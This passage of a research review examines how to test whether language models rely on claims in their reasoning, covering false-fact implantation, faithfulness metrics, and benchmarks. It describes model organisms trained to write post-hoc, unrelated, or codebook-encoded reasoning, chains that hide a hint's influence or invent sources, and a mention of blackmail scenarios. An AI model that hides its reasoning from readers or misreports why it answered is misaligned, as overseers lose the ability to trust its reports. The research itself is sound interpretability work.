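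The synthetic documents used words expressing surprise more often than ordinary web pages did, and the probe seems to have relied partly on signs that a claim was unusual. A model could treat a fact as surprising and still reason from it, so the probe's ability to identify a fact does not show that the model rejects it.

### Adopting a claim from the prompt

When a false fact is in the prompt, a model can use it while treating it as someone else's claim. Sutradhar and Roger (2026) distinguished this from believing the fact in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* They trained Qwen3-8B on documents about thousands of false facts, and put each document's fact before it in a marked part of the prompt. They then put new facts in the marked part and counted how often the model acted on them without citing the prompt as the source.

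On simple questions, this rate was 0.09 for the original model, 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after training on 10,000. The original model scored low in large part because it cited the prompt as its source. In a related test on 80 new facts, it acted on the fact 30% of the time, but only 8% of the time without citing the prompt.

Those citations should not count as failures in a test of influence, because a model that writes "according to the note, the train arrives at 15:30, so she can meet her friend" has used the claim and named its source. The stricter score measures whether the model treats the claim as its own knowledge, which matters more for predicting how it will respond if someone challenges the note.

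The trained model still gave way under pressure more often than models trained on documents about a single fact. Sutradhar and Roger trained it further, rewarding it for using the fact without mentioning the prompt. This raised the scores, but they warn that the model may have learned only to stop mentioning its source. They also looked for words such as "false" and "wrong" in a readout of the model's internal states. When the prompt contained a false fact, such words appeared in the readout for the original model but mostly not for the trained one. This makes it less likely that the trained model was simply role-playing, although the readout would miss disbelief that took another form.

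### Spread to neighbouring beliefs

A claim that shapes a model's inferences in other contexts should also affect how the model represents related statements. A smaller experiment tested this with probes in Llama 3 models of 3 and 8 billion parameters. After the larger model was trained on documents asserting that arithmetic gives different results in different places, the probe's average probability for implied statements rose from 0.44 to 0.60, and for their negations it fell from 0.54 to 0.28. With false advice on baking cakes, the probability of the advice itself rose by 0.38, but that of its implications hardly changed.

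Training also made the probes worse at separating plain truths from plain falsehoods, which pulls probabilities towards the middle. Unlikely statements would then seem to become more likely, which could look like spread. This effect can't explain the arithmetic result, because the two groups of statements started near the middle and moved past each other. But each group had only 20 statements, and training on ordinary mathematical text made the probes worse by about as much as training on falsehoods did.

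*Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* (2026) examined how far changes in a model's behaviour spread beyond the training topic. The researchers trained models on liberal or conservative conversations, then gave them direct political questions, broader questions about worldview, and a task that measures gender bias. The political shift weakened as the questions became less related to the training, but it still affected the gender-bias task. They also trained models on documents about factory farming, the gig economy and medical overdiagnosis. This changed the sentiment of answers to directly related questions but had no effect on loosely related questions or practical tasks.

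The paper concludes that stated preferences spread to actions more readily than facts implanted through documents. This seems to conflict with the success of synthetic documents in practical tasks, but the two studies tested different things. An oven controller needs a baking temperature, so a model that accepts 450°F can use that figure directly. A fact about factory farming may not imply any particular action without a further value judgement. The political conversations may also have taught the models to imitate a certain kind of speaker. The models would then behave consistently across topics without inferring one opinion from another.

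### Predicting choices from one inferred belief

What a model says it believes may not match its decisions. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested whether a single number, inferred from some of a model's responses to a case, could predict its other responses to that case. They used 500 cases for each of three questions: whether to test a patient for kidney disease, whether a player in the game Werewolf is the werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment will produce the higher result.

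For every case, they asked for 16 separate outputs, some of them probabilities and others decisions under different instructions. For example, the model should make the same choice whether it is told to act if the probability is above one third, told that a miss is twice as bad as a false alarm, or offered a bet at odds of two to one.

Write z for the inferred degree of belief, from 0 to 1, and logit(p) for the log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). For each yes-or-no decision, the statistical model assumes

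logit P(yes) = α + β × logit(z)

where α and β describe how that decision depends on the belief. If β is 4 and α is 2.77, the model is equally likely to answer yes or no when z is one third. At z = 0.5 it answers yes about 94% of the time, and at z = 0.2 about 6%. Smolin and Wilder estimated α and β from one set of cases. In new cases, they inferred z from the stated probabilities and used it to predict the decisions, then did the reverse.

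One measure was how often the predictions put two responses in the right order, where guessing would score 0.5. Predictions for the most capable models scored between 0.8 and 0.95, and those for weaker models scored much lower. Predictions for the capable models remained accurate for kinds of instruction and areas not used in the fitting. Inferring two numbers instead of one did not detectably improve the predictions.

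Inferring a model's beliefs from its decisions provides a check on its own reports. Smolin and Wilder compared stated probabilities with decisions and found that the statements were fairly good measures of the inferred belief, especially in capable models. The method can also reveal a coherent belief behind a badly calibrated report. If a model writes "60%" whenever it acts as if the chance were 40%, its statements don't match the belief it acts on, but they still predict its choices.

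The method does not show that the stated probability caused any of the decisions. Each prompt contained the full case, so the outputs could agree because the model based each of them on the same case. To test whether the statement has an effect, an experimenter could write "the chance of kidney disease is 20%" into the model's reasoning, have the model make several different decisions from that point, and check whether they all shift as they would if the model held a single lower belief. Smolin and Wilder used part of this design when they let a model reason about a case, then questioned several copies that shared the same reasoning. The beliefs they inferred changed meaningfully as the reasoning went on.

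### From implanted facts to ordinary claims

Implanted facts are useful because the experimenter knows what changed. If a model trained on the 450°F claim designs a hotter oven and budgets for more repairs, and the original model does neither, the new fact must have contributed to both. This shows that language models can draw on one piece of information in many unfamiliar tasks. This ability is unlikely to be limited to false facts researchers added. The best results also came from plausible facts, and most claims a model makes unprompted are plausible to it.

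The main reason for doubt is that the model learned the fact from 40,000 documents covering many settings, whereas it may write a claim in its reasoning only once. Training on paraphrases of a single description worked about as well as training on varied documents for direct questions, but much less well for distant inferences. Repetition alone can therefore teach a model to state a claim without teaching it to use the claim widely.

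A claim written in a chain of thought is more like a prompted fact, because it is available to the model only while the text is in its context. Prompted facts did guide distant inferences, but they often failed under scrutiny. Ordinary claims, such as that cakes bake at 350°F, may hold up better because they agree with what the model learned in training, whereas the prompted facts were false and contradicted it.

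That agreement also makes ordinary claims hard to test. Suppose a model writes "350°F" and then designs a sensible oven. Both the temperature and the design could come from knowledge about baking stored in its weights. Training the model to accept 450°F would probably change both, which would show that they depend on that stored knowledge, but not that the design depended on the written sentence. To test that, the experimenter would have to keep the weights fixed, change the temperature only in the text, and see whether the oven design and the repair budget both change accordingly.

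## How can a test be checked against cases where the answer is known?

Doctors can check a new blood test on patients whose diagnosis they already know from a biopsy. A test of whether a language model used a stated claim is harder to check because nobody has an independent record of what the model used. Readers can't supply one, since people in Levy and colleagues' experiment identified influential sentences barely better than chance. In tasks with a fixed rule, such as Somov and colleagues' grading rubrics, the rule determines which conclusion follows from a claim but doesn't show whether the model relied on that claim.

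To check a test, researchers build ground-truth cases, which are models or tasks where they already know whether the conclusion depends on the claim. They need both dependent cases, where the conclusion must depend on the claim, and independent cases, where it cannot. A test that always returns "used" would be right about every dependent case, so only independent cases would show that it is faulty.

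### Building the two kinds of case

In the train example, an experimenter can build a dependent case by leaving the journey time out of the question. The train leaves at 14:10, the connection leaves at 15:40, and the experimenter asks the model to write down a random journey time between 60 and 120 minutes and then work out whether the traveller makes the connection. If the model gives many numbers similar probabilities, the sampling rule chooses the number outside the network, so the activations before the number can't contain that choice. If the verdict consistently fits the number across samples, it must depend on the written text. Models often favour certain numbers, so the experimenter should check the probabilities first.

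Cases where the verdict is known not to depend on the claim are harder to construct. With an open model, an experimenter can block attention from all later tokens to the tokens of the claim. The experimenter must also supply the token right after the claim, because the model predicts it from the claim's last token. The verdict then can't depend on the claim, because only attention carries information between positions. If a probe still finds 15:45 in the activations near the verdict, it isn't detecting use of the claim. This method can't check tests that edit the claim's text, because blocking attention also stops the disturbance that makes those edits misleading.

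Liu, Williams-King and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models*, used training instead. They built "model organisms", which are models deliberately trained to show a particular behaviour, from the open reasoning model OLMo-3-7B-Think. They chose three kinds of puzzle that another small model solved less than 20% of the time without written reasoning and more than 90% of the time with it. They then trained four versions on 5,000 examples of each puzzle:

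- **Healthy control:** the model learns from correct reasoning.
- **Post-hoc:** the prompt already contains the correct answer, and the model learns to write the usual reasoning anyway.
- **Internalized:** the model learns to write reasoning about a different puzzle and then give the right answer.
- **Encoded:** a fixed codebook replaces numerals and key words, so the reasoning matters but a reader can't follow it.

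One of their metrics, called necessity, compares the probability of the model's answer after its reasoning (p₁) with the probability when it must answer without any (p₀):

necessity = (ln p₁ − ln p₀) / −(ln p₁ + ln p₀)

The other two metrics replace the reasoning with a paraphrase or with irrelevant reasoning of the same length. The paper reports that the three metrics identify the problems trained into the models and tell them apart. But the necessity score is hard to interpret when a model is very confident. A fall in confidence from 90% to 10% gives a score of 0.91, while a fall from 99.9% to 99%, which hardly matters, gives 0.82.

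The ground truth is also uncertain. In the post-hoc version, the prompt already gives the answer, so the model doesn't need the reasoning. Liu and colleagues argue that the reasoning therefore cannot contribute, but the model could still copy its answer from the end of the reasoning instead of from the prompt. The internalized version is a better example of an answer that doesn't depend on the reasoning, since reasoning about dates doesn't help identify the largest island on a map. For the control, the researchers acknowledge that no definitive label exists for healthy reasoning, and they assume that training on verified reasoning does no harm.

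### One answer, two reasons

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, edit a model's knowledge in two ways that leave its answer the same but change the reason for it. The explanation that fits one edit should then be faithful to that version of the model and unfaithful to the other.

One of their questions is whether the baseball player Satchel Paige professionally plays baseball. Suppose one version of the model learns that he plays hurling and the other that he plays cricket. Both should answer "No", but for different reasons. A good metric, applied to the hurling version, should give the hurling explanation the higher score. Causal diagnosticity is the share of pairs that the metric ranks correctly:

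D = (1/N) × number of pairs in which F(e₁, M₁) > F(e₂, M₁)

Here F is the metric, M₁ is one edited model, e₁ is the explanation that fits it, e₂ is the explanation that fits the other model, and N is the number of pairs. Ties count as half, so chance performance is 0.5.

The Early Answering metric cuts an explanation to its first third and measures how far the probability of the answer falls. The hurling model gave "No" a probability of 0.96 after the full explanation, "Satchel Paige professionally plays the sport hurling, not baseball", and 0.05 after the fragment "Satchel Paige profess", so the score is 0.91. If cutting the cricket explanation lowered the same model's probability from 0.90 to 0.05, that explanation would score 0.85, and the metric would have ranked the pair correctly.

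The benchmark has four tasks:

- **Fact-checking:** questions like the one about Satchel Paige.
- **Analogy:** "Athens is to Greece like Paris is to ___". One version of the model has the real capitals. The other has different ones, so it can rely only on Paris being a city in France.
- **Object counting:** how many of "countertop", "grape" and "kiwifruit" are fruits. The answer is two, and it stays two if an edit turns the countertop into a fruit and the grape into furniture.
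- **Multi-hop reasoning:** 200 questions that need several facts. To illustrate the edits, the researchers ask whether more people today are related to Genghis Khan than to Julius Caesar, and give Khan either seven or eleven children, both more than Caesar's three.

Zaman and Srivastava tested six metrics, one of them in two forms. Four adapt Lanham and colleagues' experiments with truncation, filler text, mistakes and paraphrases, but measure changes in probability instead of counting changed answers. Simulatability measures whether an explanation helps a second model predict the answer. CC-SHAP estimates how much each word of the input contributes to the answer and to the explanation, then compares the two patterns. The table gives the scores for Qwen 2.5-7B and Gemma 2 9B, in that order.

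| Metric | Fact-checking | Analogy | Object counting | Multi-hop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC-SHAP, explanation after answer | 0.55, 0.54 | 0.35, 0.90 | 0.55, 0.47 | 0.44, 0.66 |
| Simulatability | 0.50, 0.51 | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.50, 0.51 |
| Early Answering | 0.76, 0.84 | 0.53, 0.86 | 0.57, 0.72 | 0.47, 0.44 |
| Filler Tokens | 0.83, 0.89 | 0.56, 0.81 | 0.63, 0.84 | 0.68, 0.59 |
| Adding Mistakes | 0.53, 0.43 | 0.59, 0.64 | 0.61, 0.58 | 0.54, 0.40 |
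| Paraphrasing | 0.56, 0.53 | 0.54, 0.43 | 0.43, 0.39 | 0.45, 0.53 |
| CC-SHAP, explanation before answer | 0.56, 0.60 | 0.32, 0.94 | 0.54, 0.51 | 0.44, 0.49 |

Filler Tokens did best overall and was the only metric significantly better than guessing on every task with both models.

Many of the other scores are close to 0.5, partly because some metrics are too coarse. Simulatability scores most pairs as ties. When Zaman and Srivastava scored Filler Tokens only by whether the answer changed, its result for Qwen on fact-checking fell from 0.83 to 0.50. Corruptions may also miss the words that distinguish the two explanations. Adding Mistakes swaps only one word, as when it turned "Tokyo is a city in Japan" into "Tokyo is a city in desert". A fragment like "Satchel Paige profess" can also affect a model's output simply because it is broken text.

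Even the success of Filler Tokens may not show that it detects whether a model uses its explanation. The original version replaces every character with three dots. When the researchers replaced the whole explanation with a single set of dots, the metric's score for Qwen on fact-checking rose to 0.948. Both explanations being compared then become the same text, so the answer's probability after corruption is the same for both, and their ranking depends only on its probability before corruption. The 0.948 therefore means that Qwen was usually more confident after an explanation that agreed with its edit than after one that contradicted it. Stars, dashes, dollar signs and paragraph marks also gave 0.948, as they should if the filler cancels out. The metric could be scoring explanations higher for agreeing with the edit, whether or not the model used them to reach its answer.

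### Did the edits change the reasoning?

In the main experiments, the edit is only a sentence in the prompt, such as "New Fact: Satchel Paige professionally plays the sport hurling." The two "models" are the same network with different prompts. The new fact gives the model a different possible reason for its answer, but the model might not use that reason.

Zaman and Srivastava checked the edits by comparing perplexity, which is lower when a model assigns a text higher probability. The edited model's own explanation should have lower perplexity than the other one. Nearly all pairs passed on fact-checking, but fewer than half passed on analogies, probably because the edits contradicted very well-known facts about capitals. CC-SHAP's 0.94 for Gemma on analogies is therefore hard to count as a success. Passing the check doesn't prove much either, because an explanation that repeats a sentence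 from the prompt will have low perplexity even if the model never reasons from it.

The researchers also edited Qwen's weights directly, using MEMIT. On fact-checking, every metric then scored between 0.476 and 0.541, but the success rate of the edits had dropped by nearly 50%, so these scores may reflect failed edits more than bad metrics. On analogies, where MEMIT's edits succeeded more often than edits made in the prompt, Filler Tokens scored 0.768 and Early Answering 0.227. Random guessing would score about 0.5, so Early Answering consistently favored the wrong explanation.

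The explanations in the main experiments were synthetic, written to fit the edits. When Qwen wrote its own explanations instead, Filler Tokens scored between 0.485 and 0.528, and Paraphrasing scored best overall. On two of the tasks, however, Qwen's explanations often failed to reflect the edits, so it was uncertain which explanation in a pair was faithful.

### Labels from hints and annotators

BonaFide, a benchmark by Gur-Arieh and colleagues (2026), gets part of its ground truth from hints. *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (2026) describes one BonaFide setting in which every hint is misleading, such as a fake error message or security audit. When a chain of thought's answer follows the hint, the benchmark labels the chain faithful if it acknowledges relying on the hint, and unfaithful if it leaves the hint out or attributes the answer to an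 invented source.

These labels have a firmer basis than a reader's impression, because the experimenter planted the hint and a model that gives the same wrong answer very probably got it from the hint. But like the labels in other hint tests, they record whether the chain of thought mentions the hint's influence, not whether the model used the claims it wrote. If the hint led the model to write a false claim and reason from it, a researcher who scored a test against the label "unfaithful" would count a correct result of "used" as an error.

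The balance of labels also affects how impressive a score is. *Verbalising Model's Computation* used 1,016 BonaFide chains from ten models, of which 87.5% were unfaithful, so a detector that always answered "unfaithful" would be right 87.5% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

*FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) uses kappa to compare metrics with annotated labels. On its logic questions, Adding Mistakes agreed with 82.7% of the labels for one of the four models, but its kappa was only 0.30 because chance would have produced about 75% agreement. For the other three models, its kappa was between 0.06 and 0.22, and Early Answering's was between −0.15 and 0.13.

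Weak agreement could result from flaws in the metrics or in the labels, because annotators have to judge a hidden process from its text. Researchers can also misread the labels. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) found that the documentation of a human-labeled benchmark did not match its data on the meaning of four label codes. The labels were sound, but a researcher who trusted the documentation would have tested against the wrong categories.

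### Does improving one metric improve the others?

Without a secure ground truth, researchers can still ask whether different metrics measure the same thing. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, presents FaithMATE, a framework developed with several colleagues that investigates this through training. They sample 40 chains of thought for a question, score them with one metric, and train the model on the chain with the highest score, in some runs contrasting it with the lowest. They then measure the trained model with every metric. The transfer from metric i to metric j is

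δ(i, j) = score on j after training towards i − score on j before training

The experiments used three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, two multiple-choice datasets and six metrics. Four metrics corrupt the text, and the fifth is CC-SHAP. The sixth, the parametric metric, makes the model unlearn the knowledge in one reasoning step and checks whether its answer changes.

| Trained towards | Measured with | Cases that improved |
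|---|---|---|
| a text-corruption metric | the parametric metric | 40 of 48 |
| the parametric metric | text-corruption metrics and CC-SHAP | 47 of 55 |
| a text-corruption metric | another text-corruption metric | 96 of 144 |

Training towards one metric often improved scores on others, but a third of the comparisons between text-corruption metrics showed no improvement. Training towards Adding Mistakes made the Paraphrasing score worse in 8 of 12 cases. Sun suggests that a model scores well on Paraphrasing by keeping its answer when the wording changes, but scores well on the other three by changing its answer when the text is corrupted.

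If two metrics both accurately measure how much a model uses its reasoning, both should rise when the model uses it more. If one rises and the other falls, at least one must also be measuring something else, but this result isn't enough to tell which.

Agreement between these tests is weaker evidence than disagreement, because they share a calculation. Early Answering, Adding Mistakes and Filler Tokens all take the probability of the answer after the intact reasoning and subtract its probability after the reasoning is corrupted. A model could therefore score better on all three merely by becoming more confident after its own reasoning, or by becoming easier to disrupt. In Llama 3.1 8B, combining the changes from training towards Early Answering and Filler Tokens raised the Early Answering score from 0.12 to 0.38 and the Filler Tokens score from 0.15 to 0.38, but the Paraphrasing score moved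 further from its ideal value of 0. The model may have relied more on its reasoning, or any change to the text may have disrupted its answers more. Sun treats the metrics as proxies and does not claim to have verified them.

### How often is a positive result right?

Suppose a test on good reference cases returns "used" for 80 of 100 dependent cases and 20 of 100 independent ones. The chance that a positive result is right also depends on what share of ordinary claims the model uses. The table shows the expected results for 1,000 ordinary claims.

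| Claims the model really uses | Correct "used" results | False "used" results | Positive results that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 400 | 100 | 80% |
| 100 | 80 | 180 | 31% |

In general, if s is the share of dependent cases that the test flags, f the share of independent cases that it flags, and b the share of claims that the model uses, then

P(used | flagged) = s × b / (s × b + f × (1 − b))

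If the model uses only one claim in ten, the test is good at ruling out use even though it is poor at establishing it. It reports "not used" for 740 claims, and about 720 of those results, or 97%, are correct.

Nobody knows b beforehand, but the experimenter can estimate it from q, the share of ordinary claims that the test flags:

b = (q − f) / (s − f)

If the test flags 26% of ordinary claims, b is (0.26 − 0.20) / (0.80 − 0.20) = 10%, so the raw figure of 26% greatly overstates how often the model uses its claims. But with 20 false alarms in 100 independent cases, the true false-alarm rate could easily be anywhere from 13% to 29%. At 13%, b would be about 19%, and at 26% or more it would be zero. An experimenter who expects the model to use few of its claims therefore needs far more than 100 independent cases.

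Those cases should also include the disturbances that the test itself causes. *Why2Speak* (2026), a study of models that decide whether to intervene in a conversation, found that counting changed decisions substantially overestimated how much the decisions depended on reasoning, because disrupting the reasoning's format was enough to change behaviour. A modest but statistically reliable effect remained in a comparison with neutral filler. Using an independent case without such disruption would have underestimated f.

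### From test models to ordinary ones

Training a model to serve as a reference case can damage it in other ways. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) re-examined 80 small models that another team had trained to follow a hidden rule, for example when deciding whether to buy a car. On average, these models kept 86% of the original model's score for conversation quality, but only 47% on a measure of how closely their written reasoning resembled the original's. One model, trained to answer only "yes" or "no", gave no explanation when asked for one.

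The researchers retrained all 80 models with direct preference optimization, keeping the same rules, and restored much of the general ability the models had lost. They then compared how well nine interpretability tools helped an auditor find the rules. The logit lens, which reads a network's intermediate activations as if they were its final word predictions, improved most on the models that had recovered most. In a second collection of 19 models, its success correlated at 0.76 with scores on a general knowledge exam. These tools are for finding hidden behaviour, so the results don't give error rates for tests of stated claims, but they show that a tool can look worse than it is when the model used to check it is damaged.

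Wang and colleagues recommend checking a reference model's knowledge, conversation and naturalness as well as the trained behaviour. They also suggest averaging its weights with those of the original model:

new weights = (1 − q) × original weights + q × trained weights

where q is between 0 and 1. For an independent case, this remedy has a cost. A model trained to ignore its reasoning may start using it again as q falls, so the experimenter would have to establish its independence afresh.

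Size is another obstacle. Zaman and Srivastava repeated part of their benchmark on three Qwen 2.5 models, all trained to follow instructions.

| Metric and task | 7 billion parameters | 32 billion | 72 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filler Tokens, analogy | 0.934 | 0.358 | 0.218 |
| Filler Tokens, object counting | 0.663 | 0.942 | 0.903 |
| Adding Mistakes, fact-checking | 0.526 | 0.681 | 0.318 |
| Paraphrasing, fact-checking | 0.488 | 0.292 | 0.758 |

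On analogies, Filler Tokens did very well with the smallest model but ranked nearly four out of five pairs the wrong way round with the largest. Failed edits are unlikely to explain the reversal, because the edits passed the perplexity check more often in larger models. If results can reverse within one family of models, error rates from a model with 7 billion parameters are poor evidence about a frontier model.

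Building reference cases in the frontier model itself would be safer. The random journey time case needs no training or access to activations, and the model writes the number itself, so the text is not foreign to it. But this case is unusually clear-cut because the model can't get the number from anywhere else. When the question gives a journey time of 95 minutes, the model can read the arrival time it wrote, recalculate it, or do some of each. A test could be right about every random number and still fail here, and no current reference case has a known correct answer for a model that does both.

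## Which sampling and scoring choices distort the results?

An experimenter can edit a claim well and still report a misleading figure, because the figure also depends on which cases they include and who scores the responses.

### Counting only correct answers

Researchers often edit a model's reasoning only when its original answer was right. For example, *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) edits 50 correct responses for each model and dataset. This restriction is convenient because an inserted mistake should then turn a right answer into a wrong one, but it can change the result. Pan and Pan (2026) calculated the size of this change in *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation*.

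Let A be 1 if the model responds appropriately to the edit and 0 if it does not, and let C be 1 if its original answer was correct and 0 if it was wrong. The response rate over all cases is the average of A, written E[A]. Among the correct cases it is E[AC] / E[C], because AC is 1 only when both are 1. The gap between the two rates is

gap = E[AC] / E[C] − E[A]

= (E[AC] − E[A] × E[C]) / E[C]

= Cov(A, C) / P(C = 1)

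The last line uses the definition of covariance, which is positive when A and C tend to be 1 together. The formula requires no assumptions about how the model works. Here is an invented example:

| Original answer | Cases | Appropriate responses | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 60 | 48 | 80% |
| Wrong | 40 | 20 | 50% |
| All | 100 | 68 | 68% |

The covariance is 0.48 − 0.68 × 0.60 = 0.072. Dividing it by 0.60 gives 0.12, the 12-point difference between 80% and 68%. The gap is zero if the model always answers correctly, or if its correctness is unrelated to its response. The gap can also be negative. On recall questions, a model may be right most often when it ignores its written steps, and the filter would then understate how much it uses them.

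Filtering for correct answers can in theory reverse the ranking of two models. Pan and Pan give a hypothetical case in which one model responds appropriately to 45% of all edits and another to 70%. Among correct answers, the rates are 50.4% and 30.8%. This required the extreme assumption that a model relying on its reasoning without a shortcut is right only once in a thousand tries. When they raised that success rate to 10%, only 3 of about 40,000 simulated settings produced a reversal.

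Researchers measured how much real models' scores change when tasks the model first got wrong are excluded. They used arithmetic tasks in which later calculations depend on earlier results. A program computed the right answer to each task and to a version with one intermediate value changed, so they could also score the cases the model had first got wrong. GLM-5.3 solved 515 of 1,000 original tasks. It responded appropriately to the change in 299 of those and in 208 of the other 485. Its rate of appropriate responses was therefore 50.7% across all tasks and 58.1% across those it had first solved, a gap of 7.4 percentage points with a 95% interval from 4.3 to 10.4. Three other models had gaps of 1.6, 2.4 and 6.0 points, and the intervals for the first two included zero.

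Part of the gap arises because the filter favours easier tasks. With one editable operation, GLM-5.3 solved 75% of the originals and responded appropriately to 92% of the changes. With seven, it solved 42% and responded appropriately to 32%. Differences between tasks with different numbers of operations accounted for 42.8% of the gap, leaving most of it unexplained. Pan and Pan present this as an association, not as the causal effect of difficulty. The number of operations is also an imperfect measure of difficulty. At 11 operations, for example, accuracy fell to 30% but the response rate rose to 55%.

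The 7.4-point figure may not apply to edits of a model's own reasoning. Pan and Pan presented each changed version as a separate task, so a model that lacked the skill to solve the original would often fail the changed version too. This made some association between A and C likely from the start.

Many tests of stated claims don't need to exclude wrong answers. Suppose a model misstates a train's arrival time as 15:35 and wrongly concludes that the traveller catches the 15:40 connection. An experimenter can still change the time to 15:50 and check whether the verdict becomes "miss". An experimenter who cares only about correct reasoning can exclude wrong answers, but should say so and also report the rate for all answers.

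Other filters also change which cases a result covers. Hint studies usually keep only responses where the model switched to the hinted answer, and Pan and Pan found one study that kept only questions the model answered the same way with and without reasoning. Resampling of blackmail scenarios showed that selecting runs by what happens after an edit is even riskier.

### Different scorers, different rankings

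Different scorers can give different results on the same cases. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) applied three scorers to the responses from *Lie to Me* in which models had switched to a hinted answer. The first searched for 38 text patterns, such as a reference to what the professor suggested. The second added a panel of three language models, which voted on the responses that the patterns had missed. The third, Claude Sonnet 4, judged whether the hint served as a reason for the answer. The table shows how often each scorer counted the hint as acknowledged.

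| Model | Patterns | Patterns and panel | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 97.5% | 98.9% | 68.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 78.4% | 94.7% | 84.9% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 66.5% | 71.9% | 81.0% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 26.5% | 37.1% | 39.7% |
| All 12 models | 74.4% | 82.6% | 69.7% |

Qwen3.5-27B ranks first of the 12 models with the panel but seventh with Claude, while OLMo-3.1-32B moves from ninth to third.

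The scorers disagreed most about hints that gave a professor's opinion. The panel version counted 97.3% of these responses as acknowledging the hint, and Claude counted 53.9%. Only the panel version counted an acknowledgement in 883 of 2,034 cases, and only Claude did in two. In a typical disagreement, the model notes that the professor suggested B, analyses the problem and says that it also arrives at B. The patterns match the mention, whereas Claude treats the analysis as the model's reason for choosing B. Young had no human labels to test the scorers against. Both scorers read only the text, so neither can establish whether the hint shaped the analysis.

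The same difficulty affects edits whenever someone has to interpret the continuation. For example, Jia and Mu's estimates of silent bypass depended heavily on the wording of the judge's instructions. Using tasks whose conclusions a program can check avoids the problem.

When a language model must do the scoring, human labels for some of the cases can correct its average error. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses the same adjustment as for a test's false alarms. If the judge accepts 90% of true cases and 30% of false ones, a reported rate of 60% becomes (0.6 − 0.3) / (0.9 − 0.3) = 50%. The number of human labels limits the precision of the corrected rate. With these error rates and a reported rate of 30%, an interval narrower than 10 points requires about 200 labelled cases, however many responses the judge scores.

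Applying the same correction to different models can mislead when the judge's error rates differ between them. Suppose two models each have a true rate of 50%, and the judge accepts 90% of true cases for both. If it rejects 70% of false cases for the first model and 90% for the second, the measured rates are 60% and 50%. Correcting both with the first model's error rates gives 50% and 33%, even though the true rates are equal. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a real comparison on biology questions in which a shared correction ranked the wrong model higher with high confidence. The same problem probably affects reasoning texts, since the difference between Young's panel version and Claude ranged from −9.1 to 30.6 points across models. Experimenters who compare models should therefore label cases from each one.

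### Readers' judgements of dependence

Readers in the study by Levy and colleagues picked the influential sentence only 29% of the time, barely better than guessing, and the best participant scored 48%. They did better on reasoning from DeepSeek-R1 (37.8%) than from Qwen3-32B (20.9%). On the 25 questions where at least half of them chose the same sentence, that choice was correct only 10 times (40%, with a 95% interval of roughly 23% to 59%), so even the majority may have done little better than guessing.

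The answer key relied on a language model as judge. After the researchers deleted an earlier sentence, the judge rated how similar the old and new versions of the later one were on a ten-point scale. The researchers counted a rating of 2 or lower as a change and 8 or higher as no change, and dropped everything in between. They checked 200 of the ratings by hand and found no errors, which suggests an error rate below about 1.5% if the sample was representative. The judge was probably accurate, but the test covers only clear-cut changes in wording or content.

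The study's definition of a change is a bigger problem. In one question, the model originally wrote "So, 16 divided by 4 is 4." After the researchers deleted the sentence in which it said it would calculate 25% of 16, it began "So, 25% of 16 is 0.25", apparently the same calculation in another form. In another question, after they deleted "Okay, let's see" from the start of the reasoning, the model replaced a later "Wait, is that right?" with a statement about the total cost. The most popular answer to that question was the sentence that calculated the discounted price, which is a sensible choice for someone looking for a premise but was wrong by the study's definition.

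The models also always wrote the most likely next token, so a deletion that lowers the original token's probability from 51% to 49% can change the whole sentence, while one that lowers it from 99% to 51% changes nothing. The study is therefore good evidence that readers can't predict what a deletion will do to the next sentence, but weaker evidence that they misjudge which claims support a conclusion.

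In *ReasoningFlow*, Lee, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) had pairs of annotators mark how the steps in 31 reasoning texts relate to one another. The annotators agreed closely on the links, scoring 0.92 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers then compared such links with a causal measure, which hides an earlier step from the model's attention and records how the model's predictions for a later step change. For QwQ-32B's solutions to competition problems, the measure identified linked steps no better than picking the nearest steps did.

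The mismatch could have several causes, since a language model drew the links for most of the texts and attention masking has flaws too. But agreement between readers is not enough to show that a model used one step to write another. Lee and colleagues likewise found that 79.6% of the erroneous steps in reasoning models had no link to the final answer, but this figure describes the written argument, and an unlinked error may still have influenced the model.

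### Harmless edits as controls

A model may change its answer after almost any edit. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical questions, and DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer 14.9% of the time. When they paraphrased a sentence instead, it changed its answer 14.1% of the time. Without the paraphrase result, the gender result would look like evidence that the model was especially sensitive to gender.

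The harmless edit should change about as much text as the edit under test. When Yang and colleagues asked whether patients could manage at home, Llama-3.1-8B changed 6% of its answers after a paraphrase that altered 5% of the tokens and 14% after one that altered 60%. To check that their method could detect a real effect, they also asked whether the patient was male, and swapping the patient's gender changed 87% of the model's answers.

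Repeated sampling does not replace a paraphrase control. In a reanalysis of medical triage questions, 14 of 24 effects were larger than the variation between repeated answers to an unchanged prompt, but 12 of those 14 could not be distinguished from the effect of paraphrasing the prompt. The two comparisons used different statistics, which may explain part of the drop from 14 effects to 2.

These experiments edited questions, so their rates don't apply directly to edited reasoning. A suitable control for a stated claim might reword "it arrives at 15:45" as "it gets in at 15:45". The rewording should be small, because paraphrasing a chain of thought lowered accuracy in tests by von Recum and colleagues.

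Counting changed answers can also hide a small but consistent effect. In another of Yang and colleagues' experiments, Qwen3-32B read biographies and decided whether each person was a professor or a nurse. Changing the gender in a biography to female lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5, yet the share of answers that changed was only 0.7 percentage points higher for gender swaps than for paraphrases. Experimenters should record answer probabilities, where available, as well as final choices.

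### A worked report

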